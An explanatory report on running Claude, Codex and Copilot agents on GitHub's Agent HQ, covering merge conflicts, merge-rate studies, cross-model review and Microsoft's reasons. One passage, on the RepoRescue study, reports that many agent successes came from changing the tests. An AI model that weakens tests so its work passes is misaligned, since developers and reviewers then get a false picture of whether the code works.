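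By December 2026, VS Code's guide recommended Copilot's harness for everyday work, and the older built-in harness, Local, was due to be removed by February 2027. Claude was available by default, while programmers had to add Codex themselves. They could also pay for Claude with an Anthropic key, or for Codex through a ChatGPT account, instead of using Copilot's allowance. The guide now describes Cloud as a place where Copilot's harness runs, but GitHub's documentation lists VS Code among the places where customers can start Claude and Codex as cloud agents.

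### The promised support in Copilot CLI

On 25 February, three weeks after Rodriguez promised that Copilot CLI would support Claude and Codex, GitHub (2026) moved the tool from preview to full release. Users could choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but could run them only inside Copilot's harness. GitHub did not mention the Claude and Codex agents.

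The programmer also could not use Claude or Codex by sending a task from the terminal to the cloud. Typing "&" before a request passed it to Copilot's own cloud agent, and so did the `/delegate` command, which GitHub (2025) had introduced in October. When GitHub extended Claude and Codex to Pro and Business the next day, it again named only github.com, GitHub Mobile and VS Code as places to use them.

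GitHub's documentation still does not list the terminal as a place to start a session. One version of its page on third-party agents, from when a session used one premium request, lists five starting points: the Agents tab, issues, pull requests, GitHub Mobile and VS Code. A later version, published after GitHub began charging in AI credits, lists the same five. Documentation can lag behind a product, so this does not prove that GitHub gave up the plan, but as of December 2026 there is no confirmation that it has added terminal support. Programmers who want Anthropic's or OpenAI's harness in the terminal can still run Claude Code or Codex CLI outside Copilot.

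## Running Claude, Codex and Copilot side by side on one repository

When Claude and Codex entered preview in February 2026, GitHub told customers that they could assign an issue to Claude, Codex, Copilot "or all three". Each agent works separately and submits its own draft pull request. A team that assigns all three can choose between three solutions but has to read each of them.

### One bug, three pull requests

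The following example is invented, including what each agent does. The order history in Ana's online shop shows 20 orders per page. A customer with 45 orders complains that one is missing, because the first page ends with order 20 and the second begins with order 22. A colleague opens an issue about the bug, and Ana selects Claude, Codex and Copilot in the Assignees menu.

GitHub starts three separate sessions. Copilot corrects the line that calculates where the second page starts and adds a test with 45 orders. Claude finds the same mistake in the shop's product search, so it moves the calculation into one function that both pages use and tests both. Codex drops page numbers and has the shop load the orders that follow the last one on the screen. A new order that arrives while the customer is browsing then can't push the others onto the wrong page.

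Each agent has now opened a draft pull request from its own branch. Ana lets the automated tests run on all three, and they pass. Copilot's fix is the quickest to read but leaves product search broken. Codex fixed a problem nobody had reported, and its change would break customers' saved links to particular pages. Ana prefers Claude's version, although it crashes if someone asks for page four when there are only three. She asks Claude in a comment to make the code show an empty page instead, and Claude pushes another commit.

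Ana copies Codex's point about newly arriving orders into a separate issue, then closes the Codex and Copilot pull requests without merging them. A colleague approves Claude's pull request, and the team merges it.

### What the agents share

All three agents start from the same issue, repository and team instructions, and perhaps from Copilot Memory. They do not share a machine, a branch or a session log, and each runs its own company's harness. Codex and Copilot therefore do not start work when Ana comments to Claude about the empty page. GitHub's launch instructions have no step where the agents divide the work or exchange results. However, the agents can read pull requests, so one that starts late might find another's draft. Starting all three together makes it more likely that their solutions are independent.

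Differences in the agents' instructions can distort the comparison. If Ana writes a rule about page numbers only in Claude's CLAUDE.md file, Codex may break the rule because it wasn't in its instructions. For a fair comparison, she can put the rule in the issue, which all three agents receive.

### Where merge conflicts arise

Copilot's and Claude's fixes change the same line, so Git could not combine them automatically. Ana avoids the conflict by merging only one. She would run into it if she tried to merge Copilot's whole branch to get its test as well. Conflicts can also arise if a colleague changes the main code while the drafts are waiting, or if Ana gives the agents three different issues that affect the same files.

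Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured how often agents' pull requests conflict. They took one pair of pull requests from each of 747 repositories, both open at the same time, and tried to merge them. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. The two groups came from different repositories, so differences between the repositories may explain some of the gap.

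Many of the conflicts involved whole files. In 26.8% of cases, one pull request deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15.1% both created the same file with different contents. Whoever resolves such a conflict must decide how to organize the code as well as which lines to keep.

Agents from different companies rarely worked at the same time in this sample. They made up 0.5% of the overlapping pairs and appeared together in 122 of 2,807 repositories. The data predates Agent HQ, which made the combination much easier to set up.

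A pull request can also conflict with the branch it is supposed to join. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 unmerged agent pull requests and found conflicts in 27.67%. The rate was 15.43% for Copilot, 26.86% for Claude Code and 32.31% for Codex. Because the sample excludes pull requests that developers did merge, these rates do not measure the risk for an agent's work in general. Changes of about two lines conflicted roughly 10% of the time, compared with nearly 30% for changes of about 25 lines.

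Even a clean merge can break the program. Suppose Claude's pull request adds a required input to the pagination function while Codex, working on another issue, adds a call without that input. Git can merge the changes because they are on different lines, but the shop no longer builds. Telling agents to edit separate files only partly helps. In a sample of 715 pairs, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 47.3% of the text conflicts were between pull requests whose authors had edited no file in common. A branch can also carry older changes from its history, and agents can do the same job twice in different files.

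### Competing solutions and divided roles

In GitHub's launch post, product chief Mario Rodriguez proposed two ways to use several agents. The first, which Ana's example follows, is to give them the same task and compare how they handle the trade-offs. The second is to give them different jobs. One or more agents check the architecture, for instance whether a change ties parts of the program together too closely. Another looks for edge cases, timing problems and assumptions that would fail with more users, and another proposes the smallest change that keeps existing features working.

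Ana could ask Copilot for the smallest fix for the missing order. On Copilot's pull request, she could then ask Claude which other pages depend on the calculation and ask Codex to look for order counts that break it. She would have to write these roles into her requests, because if she only assigned the issue to all three, each would try to fix the bug.

Dividing the work this way leaves one proposed change and two sets of comments, so there is less code to compare. One model could take all three roles with different instructions, so using outside agents makes sense only if they catch problems that Copilot would miss or are better at a particular role.

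By October 2026, GitHub had released a preview in VS Code that runs several models and harnesses on one task and shows their results side by side (GitHub, 2026). A "Judge" model can recommend one of them, and a "Synthesize" button combines ideas from the others. This saves Ana some reading if the judge reliably distinguishes correct changes from ones that only look correct.

### Which agents' pull requests get merged

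If one agent were clearly better, Ana could skip the comparison and always use that one. Much of the public evidence on this comes from AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the collection, and the version in *AIDev* (2026) has 932,791 pull requests that Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor wrote in 116,211 repositories. The data stops on 1 August 2025, six months before developers could assign issues to Claude and Codex on GitHub.

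*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong et al., 2026) covers 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev that had at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests in popular Python repositories, with data up to November 2025, and adjusts for differences between repositories. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 71,677 pull requests from December 2024 to October 2025 and counts those still open as not merged.

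| Study | Codex | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinna and colleagues, reviewed pull requests | 77.9% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted for repository | 73.5% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, unadjusted | 82.9% | 65.4% | 50.8% |

Copilot ranks last of the three in each study, but the order of Codex and Claude Code depends on the method. In the Python data, developers merged 90% of Codex pull requests (5,451 of 6,057) and 76% of Claude Code's (166 of 219). Claude Code ranks ahead of Codex after the adjustment, which suggests that many of the Codex pull requests were in repositories that merge most of what they receive. The adjusted gap between the two was not statistically significant, but Claude Code's lead over Copilot was.

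The type of task often matters more than the agent. Pinna and colleagues found that developers merged 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of changes meant to make a program faster. Codex had the highest rate for bug fixes, at 83.0%, and its lead over Copilot there was statistically significant but small. Claude Code had the highest rates for documentation and new features. But with only 139 Claude Code pull requests in the sample, none of its differences from other agents was statistically significant.

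The agents also opened pull requests at different stages, which affects the comparison with Copilot. Copilot opened drafts early, so its abandoned attempts stayed on the record, while Codex users could discard a failed attempt before opening a pull request. Yu and colleagues found a group of Copilot pull requests, mostly single-commit drafts, of which developers merged 13.2%. Excluding that group raises Copilot's merge rate to only 55.1%, so these drafts explain a small part of the gap. Codex on GitHub now opens draft pull requests too, so its earlier merge rate may not hold there.

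Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, attributed about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stay open to differences between repositories. In a sample of 33,596 agent pull requests, developers or automated rules made 57.7% of the merges within six minutes. Only 39.7% of all the pull requests drew a review or comment from another account. A quick merge may mean that a developer had already checked the code elsewhere, or that nobody checked it.

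Yu and colleagues tested how much the agent's name helps predict whether a pull request is merged. Their model ranked a merged pull request above an unmerged one about 83% of the time. Scrambling the agents' names lowered its score by less than one percentage point, while scrambling the repositories' earlier activity lowered it by seven. The test may understate the agent's influence, because the model also used the type of account behind the commits, and some agents work through their own bot accounts.

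Agents still have a lower merge rate than people in most of this work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which developers merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human-written pull requests from the same authors and projects. It also lists abandonment, duplicates and failing tests as common reasons for rejection. But when Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people, they found that the agents' changes introduced bugs at similar or lower rates.

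None of these studies gave the same issue to several agents, so they cannot show whether Ana gains anything from doing that. If more teams do, merge rates will become harder to interpret. A team that always assigns three agents and merges one solution has a merge rate of 33%, even if all three solutions are correct.

### Whether several attempts solve more bugs

Tests on fixed sets of problems are better evidence here because every agent attempts the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a change solves each one. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single system solved 396 issues, and that other systems in a pool solved another 47, for a combined total of 443.

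Codex and Claude Code also complemented each other on a harder task, restoring compatibility across whole repositories. *RepoRescue* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 in Codex with four systems that ran different models in Claude Code's harness. Together they succeeded on 62.7% of 193 repositories, 10.9 percentage points more than Codex alone. The gain fell to 5.2 points when the researchers stopped counting successes that depended on changes to the tests. This stricter rule eliminated between 38% and 53% of each Claude Code system's successes, but only 4% of Codex's. A developer comparing several drafts should therefore check whether an agent fixed the code or weakened the test.

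These pooled results assume that someone always picks the right solution. The method in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, which combines pieces of different patches, solved 426 of the 500 issues, recovering about two-thirds of the possible gain over the best single system. In *RepoRescue*, a simple vote requiring at least three of five systems to agree had a success rate of 45.1%, lower than the best system achieved alone. Majority voting discards a correct fix if only one agent finds it.

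A reviewing model can make the wrong choice too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 90 changes to the web framework Django. All the changes had passed the original tests, but the researchers judged 55 wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The best setting, Opus at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong changes. The true error rate may be lower, since 32 of the 55 failed tests of behavior that the issue may not have required. Even so, Ana could not safely leave the decision to such a reviewer.

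Models can also be swayed by how code looks. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to choose between two solutions without saying who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. But DeepSeek and Google's Gemini also preferred Claude's solutions, 64.2% and 63.4% of the time, so most of Claude's preference for its own code was not favoritism. When only one solution had a built-in description of what the code does, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. A judge model might therefore choose the best-documented of Ana's three drafts even if another is correct.

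### Second opinions from another company's model

GitHub has built a version of the divided roles into Copilot CLI. In April 2026 it added an experimental reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a GPT model to review a Claude model's work. The review can happen after the plan, after a complicated change, or after the agent has written tests but not yet run them. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse arrangement, in which Claude reviews a GPT model's work. Both models run in Copilot's harness, so this tests mixing models and does not involve the separate Claude and Codex agents.

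In GitHub's own tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6. On long problems that affected at least three files, the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8%. In one case, the reviewer found that new code had stopped saving a value that three other files depended on. In another, it found a loop that overwrote its own results, so most search categories would have disappeared without an error message.

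These catches are useful, but they do not prove that the reviewer has to come from another company. GitHub did not report how Sonnet performed with a second Claude model as its reviewer. Any extra check might have helped, or GPT-5.4 might be a stronger reviewer than Sonnet.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did include same-model reviews. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Claude Code and Codex, 116 competition-style programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer then returned either the same program or a corrected one. The reviewer could not run the code. The percentages show how many of the final programs passed hidden tests:

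| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Having Codex review its own programs raised the number of problems solved by 15, and having Claude review them raised it by 21, so most of the improvement did not depend on using another company's model. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had worked. Claude working alone also scored slightly higher than Codex with a Claude review, at about half the cost ($0.23 per task compared with $0.44).

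Ana should not expect the same figures on her shop's code, because the problems were short, the reviewer could rewrite the program without running it, and both companies have since released newer models. The results still show a risk in letting a reviewer change working code. On GitHub, she can ask Codex to comment on Claude's pull request, then decide whether any objection is right before anyone edits the code.

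*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many errors were found by reviewers who could not make changes. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two separate Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. That supports using models from different companies, but the combination did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer. A review by a cheaper Gemini model did no better than a fresh Claude review.

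Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to overlap, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using agents from different companies therefore reduces the overlap, but as models improve, Claude and Codex may share more of the errors that remain. Approval from both agents is weaker evidence that a change is correct than approval from two independent reviewers.

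### The cost in review time

The developers' time could easily cost more than the three premium requests that the sessions used at launch. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

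An AI reviewer may not reduce the total work either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects that adopted Copilot's automatic code reviewer in 2025. Human contributors' pull requests moved through review faster, but the projects received more pull requests and the maintainers' workload rose. Pull requests from bots took longer to merge. Most of these bots followed fixed rules for tasks such as updating outside packages, so the slower merges are weak evidence about Claude or Codex.

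The SWE-bench result allows a rough estimate of the extra review time needed to compare three solutions for every issue. Suppose a team already uses the best single agent and adds two more for each of the 500 issues. It has 1,000 extra pull requests to review and can gain at most 47 more fixes, or about one for every 21 extra reviews. At ten minutes per review, each additional fix takes about three and a half hours of reading. The actual time per fix could be higher, because three agents may solve fewer issues than the study's pool and the team will not always recognize the correct solution.

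It would be cheaper to start with one agent and assign another only if the first fails or its solution looks doubtful. In the SWE-bench figures, the best single agent solves 79% of issues on its own. For the missing order, Ana could have taken Copilot's small fix and asked Claude only where else the shop used the same calculation. Comparing three full solutions makes more sense when the team has several plausible designs and a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a change to how the shop stores its orders.

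## Why Microsoft opened GitHub to competing agents

When a developer assigns a bug to Claude, Anthropic gets work that Microsoft's own agent could have done. Microsoft had several possible reasons to allow this. GitHub says customers lose less time switching between tools, and its executives want developers to keep their code on GitHub whichever agent writes it. Copilot was also losing ground to Claude Code and Cursor, and Microsoft was loosening its ties to OpenAI.

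Executives have publicly cited convenience and GitHub's position as reasons for opening GitHub to competing agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has acknowledged the competition and connected it with Agent HQ. The link to OpenAI is mostly an inference from contracts Microsoft signed at about the same time. The explanations that best fit later events are GitHub's position and the competition, although opening GitHub did not win back Copilot's lead.

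### Less switching between tools

At the February 2026 launch, GitHub promised that programmers wouldn't have to copy context between tools and would have "no new dashboards to learn". Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, had made a broader case in October 2025. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in Sources' *Microsoft's agent platform play*, that developers shouldn't have to build up "memory and context in every single tool" and should be able to use the context stored on GitHub even in outside tools.

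Some customers had this problem. Scott Gainous of the hiring-software company Hireology told TechTarget that Agent HQ was "right at the heart of what I'm trying to solve for my team".

Convenience was probably not the main reason. It would have led GitHub to offer the outside agents everywhere its customers work, with the same context as Copilot, and GitHub has done this only in part. The promised support in Copilot CLI is still unconfirmed, and so is the outside agents' access to Copilot Memory.

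Daigle still considered the work on context unfinished in June 2026. In Latent Space's *GitHub's plan for Agents*, he said he wanted an agent that builds a feature to know every specification, email and online conversation about it, but no tool he had tried did this.

Microsoft must have expected to gain something itself from helping its competitors reach GitHub customers, because the convenience of having several agents in one place explains only why customers would want this.

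### Keeping developers on GitHub

Jared Palmer, who had been a senior vice president at GitHub for ten days, told Heath that the goal was to keep GitHub "the home where development happens" no matter which AI tools developers chose, and that this required a "very arms-wide-open ecosystem". Jay Parikh, who oversees GitHub as head of Microsoft's CoreAI division, also wanted it to remain the place where developers work, and said Microsoft needed to "move faster". Heath warned that if GitHub did not become the link between agents and code, developers could gradually move their work elsewhere.

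GitHub also had reason to reassure developers about its independence. The New Stack's *GitHub Doubles Down on Openness for Its Next Chapter* (2025), an interview with Daigle from the day before the Universe conference, noted that developers were asking what would happen after Thomas Dohmke's departure and GitHub's closer integration into Microsoft. Offering competitors' agents would help ease the fear that Microsoft would favor its own products.

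Nadella made a more commercial argument a week after the conference, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He pointed out that the code from competing agents ends up in GitHub repositories anyway, so GitHub grows when Claude Code or Cursor grows, and Microsoft gets another chance to sell to their users. He said about 80% of developers who join GitHub start using Copilot in some form.

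Nadella described Agent HQ as "the cable TV of all these AI agents". A cable company sells a package of channels, most of which other companies produce. Microsoft would likewise sell one subscription that includes Codex, Claude and other agents, and could earn money whichever one a customer preferred. Nadella said, "Some of these guys can succeed along with us."

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who also took part in the interview, was less sure that GitHub's position would be enough. He put the growth of GitHub's existing market at perhaps 10% to 20% a year, while revenue from coding agents had grown about tenfold in a year. GitHub could therefore store most of the world's code and still miss most of the new spending. Nadella replied that a smaller share of a much larger market could be worth more. Microsoft has a smaller share of cloud computing than it had of the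 older server market, but the cloud business is far bigger.

The exchange suggests that Agent HQ has a commercial purpose. GitHub already had the code, and a shared subscription could bring it some of the money customers spend on agents.

Later figures support Nadella's claim about where the code goes. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 136.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents as of late August 2026, 77% of them to Claude Code. The comparison is rough because Amplifying counts Codex's work in pull requests and some other agents' work mainly in commits, which are far more numerous. In late October, Amplifying estimated that Claude Code opened 1.6 million public pull requests a week, compared with 12,025 for Copilot's agent. The counts exclude private repositories, where many of Copilot's business customers work.

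Claude Code users could already push their work to GitHub, so these figures do not show that GitHub needed Agent HQ to keep hosting their code. The counts also do not separate out the sessions that customers started and paid for through Copilot, which Microsoft's gain depends on.

Code from outside agents also costs GitHub money. Daigle told Latent Space that growth in automated work had strained GitHub's databases and computing capacity and contributed to outages. When Ana runs Claude Code on an Anthropic subscription, GitHub handles the resulting commits and tests, but Anthropic is paid for the agent. If she runs Claude through Copilot, GitHub also gets a subscription fee. No executive gave this as a reason for Agent HQ, but it makes the cable TV model more attractive.

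### Customers moving to Claude Code and Cursor

Dylan Patel estimates that Copilot had annual revenue of about $500 million at the end of 2024. By November 2025, he estimates, Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor were each earning about $1 billion a year, and Codex $700 million to $800 million. Copilot's share of the market had fallen from nearly 100% to less than 25%, even though its revenue had roughly doubled.

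Nadella stressed that Copilot was still in first place and had grown from 20 million to 26 million subscribers in the latest quarter. But he also said that if Microsoft did not compete and innovate, "we will get toppled". When Dylan Patel asked why anyone should expect Microsoft to keep winning, Nadella said he accepted that it had to be competitive, and that this was why he was optimistic about Agent HQ. This is the clearest statement from a Microsoft executive that Agent HQ was partly a response to competitors.

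Executives have since explained how Copilot fell behind. According to Daigle, after GitHub's early success with code completion, the company worked on fine-tuning (training a model further on selected data), both for Copilot in general and for individual customers. Then a new generation of general models arrived, and other companies built coding agents around them.

Nadella gave a similar account on a podcast in November 2026. He said that Microsoft had matched Cursor's agent mode, but that Claude Code then moved programming from the editor to the terminal, and that within about six months the editor had "kind of faded away" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*).

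Hireology, for example, had paused Copilot and begun to favor Claude Code. Microsoft would rather have such a customer run Claude through Copilot than cancel, because it would keep the subscription and could still persuade the team to use Copilot's own agent for some tasks. Gainous thought Agent HQ might bring his team back to Copilot, but he was speaking three months before GitHub released Claude as an agent.

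If the defense worked, Copilot's decline should have slowed or reversed after February 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. The table shows the share who used each tool at work:

| Tool | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
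| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

The January figures come from a JetBrains (2026) survey wave of more than 10,000 developers. By summer, 31% of developers used Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool, and they made up most of its users.

Offering Claude and Codex clearly did not restore Copilot's lead. It may still have prevented some cancellations, but nobody knows how many customers would have left otherwise. Developers who run Claude through Copilot might also have reported using either product, and the survey results don't show which. JetBrains sells competing tools, though its own products, at 9%, did much worse in the survey than Claude Code.

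The missing terminal support is harder to explain if Microsoft's plan was purely defensive. Nadella says that Claude Code drew programmers to the terminal, yet GitHub left the Claude and Codex agents out of Copilot CLI, the product that competes most directly with Claude Code. Microsoft may have been willing to let competitors into github.com and VS Code, where it was strong, while trying to win in the terminal with its own agent. Its treatment of its own programmers fits that interpretation.

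### Claude Code inside Microsoft

In December 2025, Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft expands internal use of Claude Code across major engineering teams* named Parikh's CoreAI division and the group responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365 among the users. Microsoft asked engineers to use Claude Code alongside Copilot and report how the two compared. It also encouraged employees with no programming background to build prototypes with Claude Code.

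A spokesperson told LeadDev that companies "regularly test and trial competing products" to understand the market. *Microsoft's unusual test*, published by heise online, questioned whether this was the whole explanation. It compared Microsoft to a baker who regularly buys a large bag of rolls from a competitor, either to study the market closely or because he isn't fully satisfied with his own.

In May 2026, Microsoft decided to cancel most of its internal Claude Code licenses and move the developers who used them to Copilot CLI, according to The Decoder, which cited The Verge. The Windows and Microsoft 365 group was to stop using Claude Code by the end of June. Microsoft said it wanted to consolidate its tools, while unnamed sources said that saving money before the end of the financial year was a major reason. Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular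 with staff.

*Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) treated the cancellations as a sign of how expensive AI tools had become for employers. Later in the year, the French site Developpez.com reported further limits on employees' use of Claude (*Meta et Microsoft limitent l'utilisation par leurs employés de l'IA « Claude » d'Anthropic*). The restrictions mainly affected internal spending, and customers could still use Claude through Microsoft's products.

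Microsoft's large internal rollout of Claude Code came after GitHub announced Agent HQ, so it cannot have prompted the decision to offer competitors' agents. But it shows that Microsoft took Claude Code seriously enough to have its engineers compare it with Copilot. The later cancellations show that Microsoft had not given up on Copilot. Although customers could choose Claude on GitHub, many of Microsoft's own programmers had to switch to Copilot, which put pressure on GitHub to improve it quickly.

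### Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Copilot had helped make Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. Nadella said in October 2025 that GitHub was "where that billion to ten billion happened". He meant that Copilot's early success had convinced him to expand Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

A company that relies on one supplier is in trouble if that supplier's models fall behind, rise in price or become available to every competitor. Offering Claude to GitHub's customers could strengthen Microsoft's relationship with a second supplier. Executives have often spoken about using several companies' models, but it is an inference that reducing reliance on one supplier was a reason for Agent HQ.

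The timing makes it plausible that Microsoft's changing relationship with OpenAI played a part. On 28 October 2025, the day GitHub announced Agent HQ, Microsoft (2025) published a new agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft could also now pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, alone or with other partners. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

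Microsoft (2026) announced a looser arrangement on 27 April 2026:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can offer its products | Models that other software calls directly only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
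| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Still in place | Ended |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the April changes as a trade. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them.

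Between the two agreements, on 18 November 2025, Microsoft made a deal with Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to BTW Media, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Under the deal, Microsoft would also offer three Claude models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and continue to provide Claude in GitHub Copilot. CNBC's *Anthropic to buy $30 billion in Azure capacity* (2025) called the deal the latest sign that Microsoft was trying to depend less on OpenAI.

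In June 2026, Microsoft added its first in-house coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, to every Copilot plan, which is consistent with it wanting more suppliers. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), Microsoft reported that the model scored higher than Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model on all four coding benchmarks it used, with a 16-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro. MAI-Code-1-Flash is also small, with 5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

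All of this shows that Microsoft wanted more than one source of models, but it is weaker evidence for why Microsoft opened GitHub to outside agents. GitHub had offered Claude models since 2024, and by the end of September 2025 its own coding agent ran on one. Microsoft could have bought more from Anthropic without offering customers Anthropic's coding agent. The first outside agent it released was OpenAI's Codex, which is a strange choice if the main aim was to depend less on OpenAI.

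Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic may have made competition easier to accept. If a developer chooses Codex over Copilot's agent, Microsoft still benefits as one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and if they choose Claude, it benefits as an investor in Anthropic. Microsoft would probably earn more from a customer who used only its own agent and model, but the investments reduce what it loses when a competitor does well.

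Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models has also created a new dependence. The introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026) says the interviewer could find no documentation that Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft AI product, worked with any models except Anthropic's. Anthropic was meanwhile moving into Microsoft's main business. *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* (Holmes, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's push into business software had worried Microsoft's investors, though Microsoft's internal usage data looked less threatening.

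### What Anthropic and OpenAI gain and risk

Anthropic and OpenAI already sold their agents directly, but offering them through a competitor could bring them to more developers. In the launch announcement, Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI said that millions more developers could now use Codex "directly in their primary workspace". Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform, said the company wanted to "meet developers where they are". These statements were promotional, but reach was a real benefit for Codex in particular, since only 27% of developers in the JetBrains survey had heard of it in January 2026. By summer the figure was 65%, although the survey does not show how much GitHub contributed.

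The partners can also reach companies that have not approved them as direct suppliers. A large company may spend months checking a new supplier's security, contract terms and data handling. If the company already pays for Copilot, an administrator can enable Claude under the existing subscription and controls. The company may still have to review Anthropic, but it does not need a separate account or payment arrangement.

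One advantage to Anthropic of supplying an agent rather than only a model is that it also controls the harness. A programmer who learns Claude's commands in VS Code can use many of them later in Claude Code.

Nadella has questioned how much a company gains by developing a model and its harness together. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, he cited MDASH, a Microsoft security product that uses several models, and said that at launch it found vulnerabilities Anthropic's Mythos model had missed. This suggests that Microsoft expects its own harness to compete with its partners' harnesses, though one security example cannot settle the question for coding.

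The main risk for the partners is that GitHub controls the relationship with the customer. Ana pays GitHub, picks an agent from GitHub's menu and reads the results on GitHub's pages. GitHub also sets her price and decides which agent is the default. If she prefers Codex next month, she can switch without canceling anything. That is convenient for her, but Anthropic, which never had her as a customer, loses her work.

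Nadella's comments to the two Patels give the partners another reason for caution. He argued that models could become interchangeable, leaving their makers with a "winner's curse" in which a company pays for an expensive breakthrough that others soon copy. A company that controls the software around the models could use data from that software to develop its own models. He also praised Copilot's "auto" setting, which chooses a model for the user and could send each task to the model that does it most cheaply. MAI-Code-1-Flash gives Microsoft a cheap model of its own for such tasks.

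Dwarkesh Patel suggested the opposite outcome. If agents learn to work for days without help and can use any interface, customers may care little about the software around the agents, and the companies that make the best models could charge thousands of dollars for access and keep most of the profit. Nadella answered that "time will tell".

Anthropic has some protection for now because Claude Code has many customers of its own, and GitHub would risk losing subscribers if it removed Claude or made it much less attractive than Copilot. OpenAI's position is similar but weaker, since Codex had less than half as many users as Claude Code in the JetBrains survey.

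### Whether a choice of agents ties customers to GitHub

A team that can switch freely between Claude, Codex and Copilot may become more dependent on GitHub, which offers all three. Each agent the team adds brings permissions, logs and routines that exist only on GitHub, so leaving the platform gets harder.

In a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Nadella said a company should have its own private tests of an AI system's work, and should be able to replace one model with another and still improve its results. "If you can, then you're in control," he said. Agent HQ helps a team meet this standard for agents, but by the same reasoning, the team depends on GitHub itself unless it could replace GitHub and keep working much as before.

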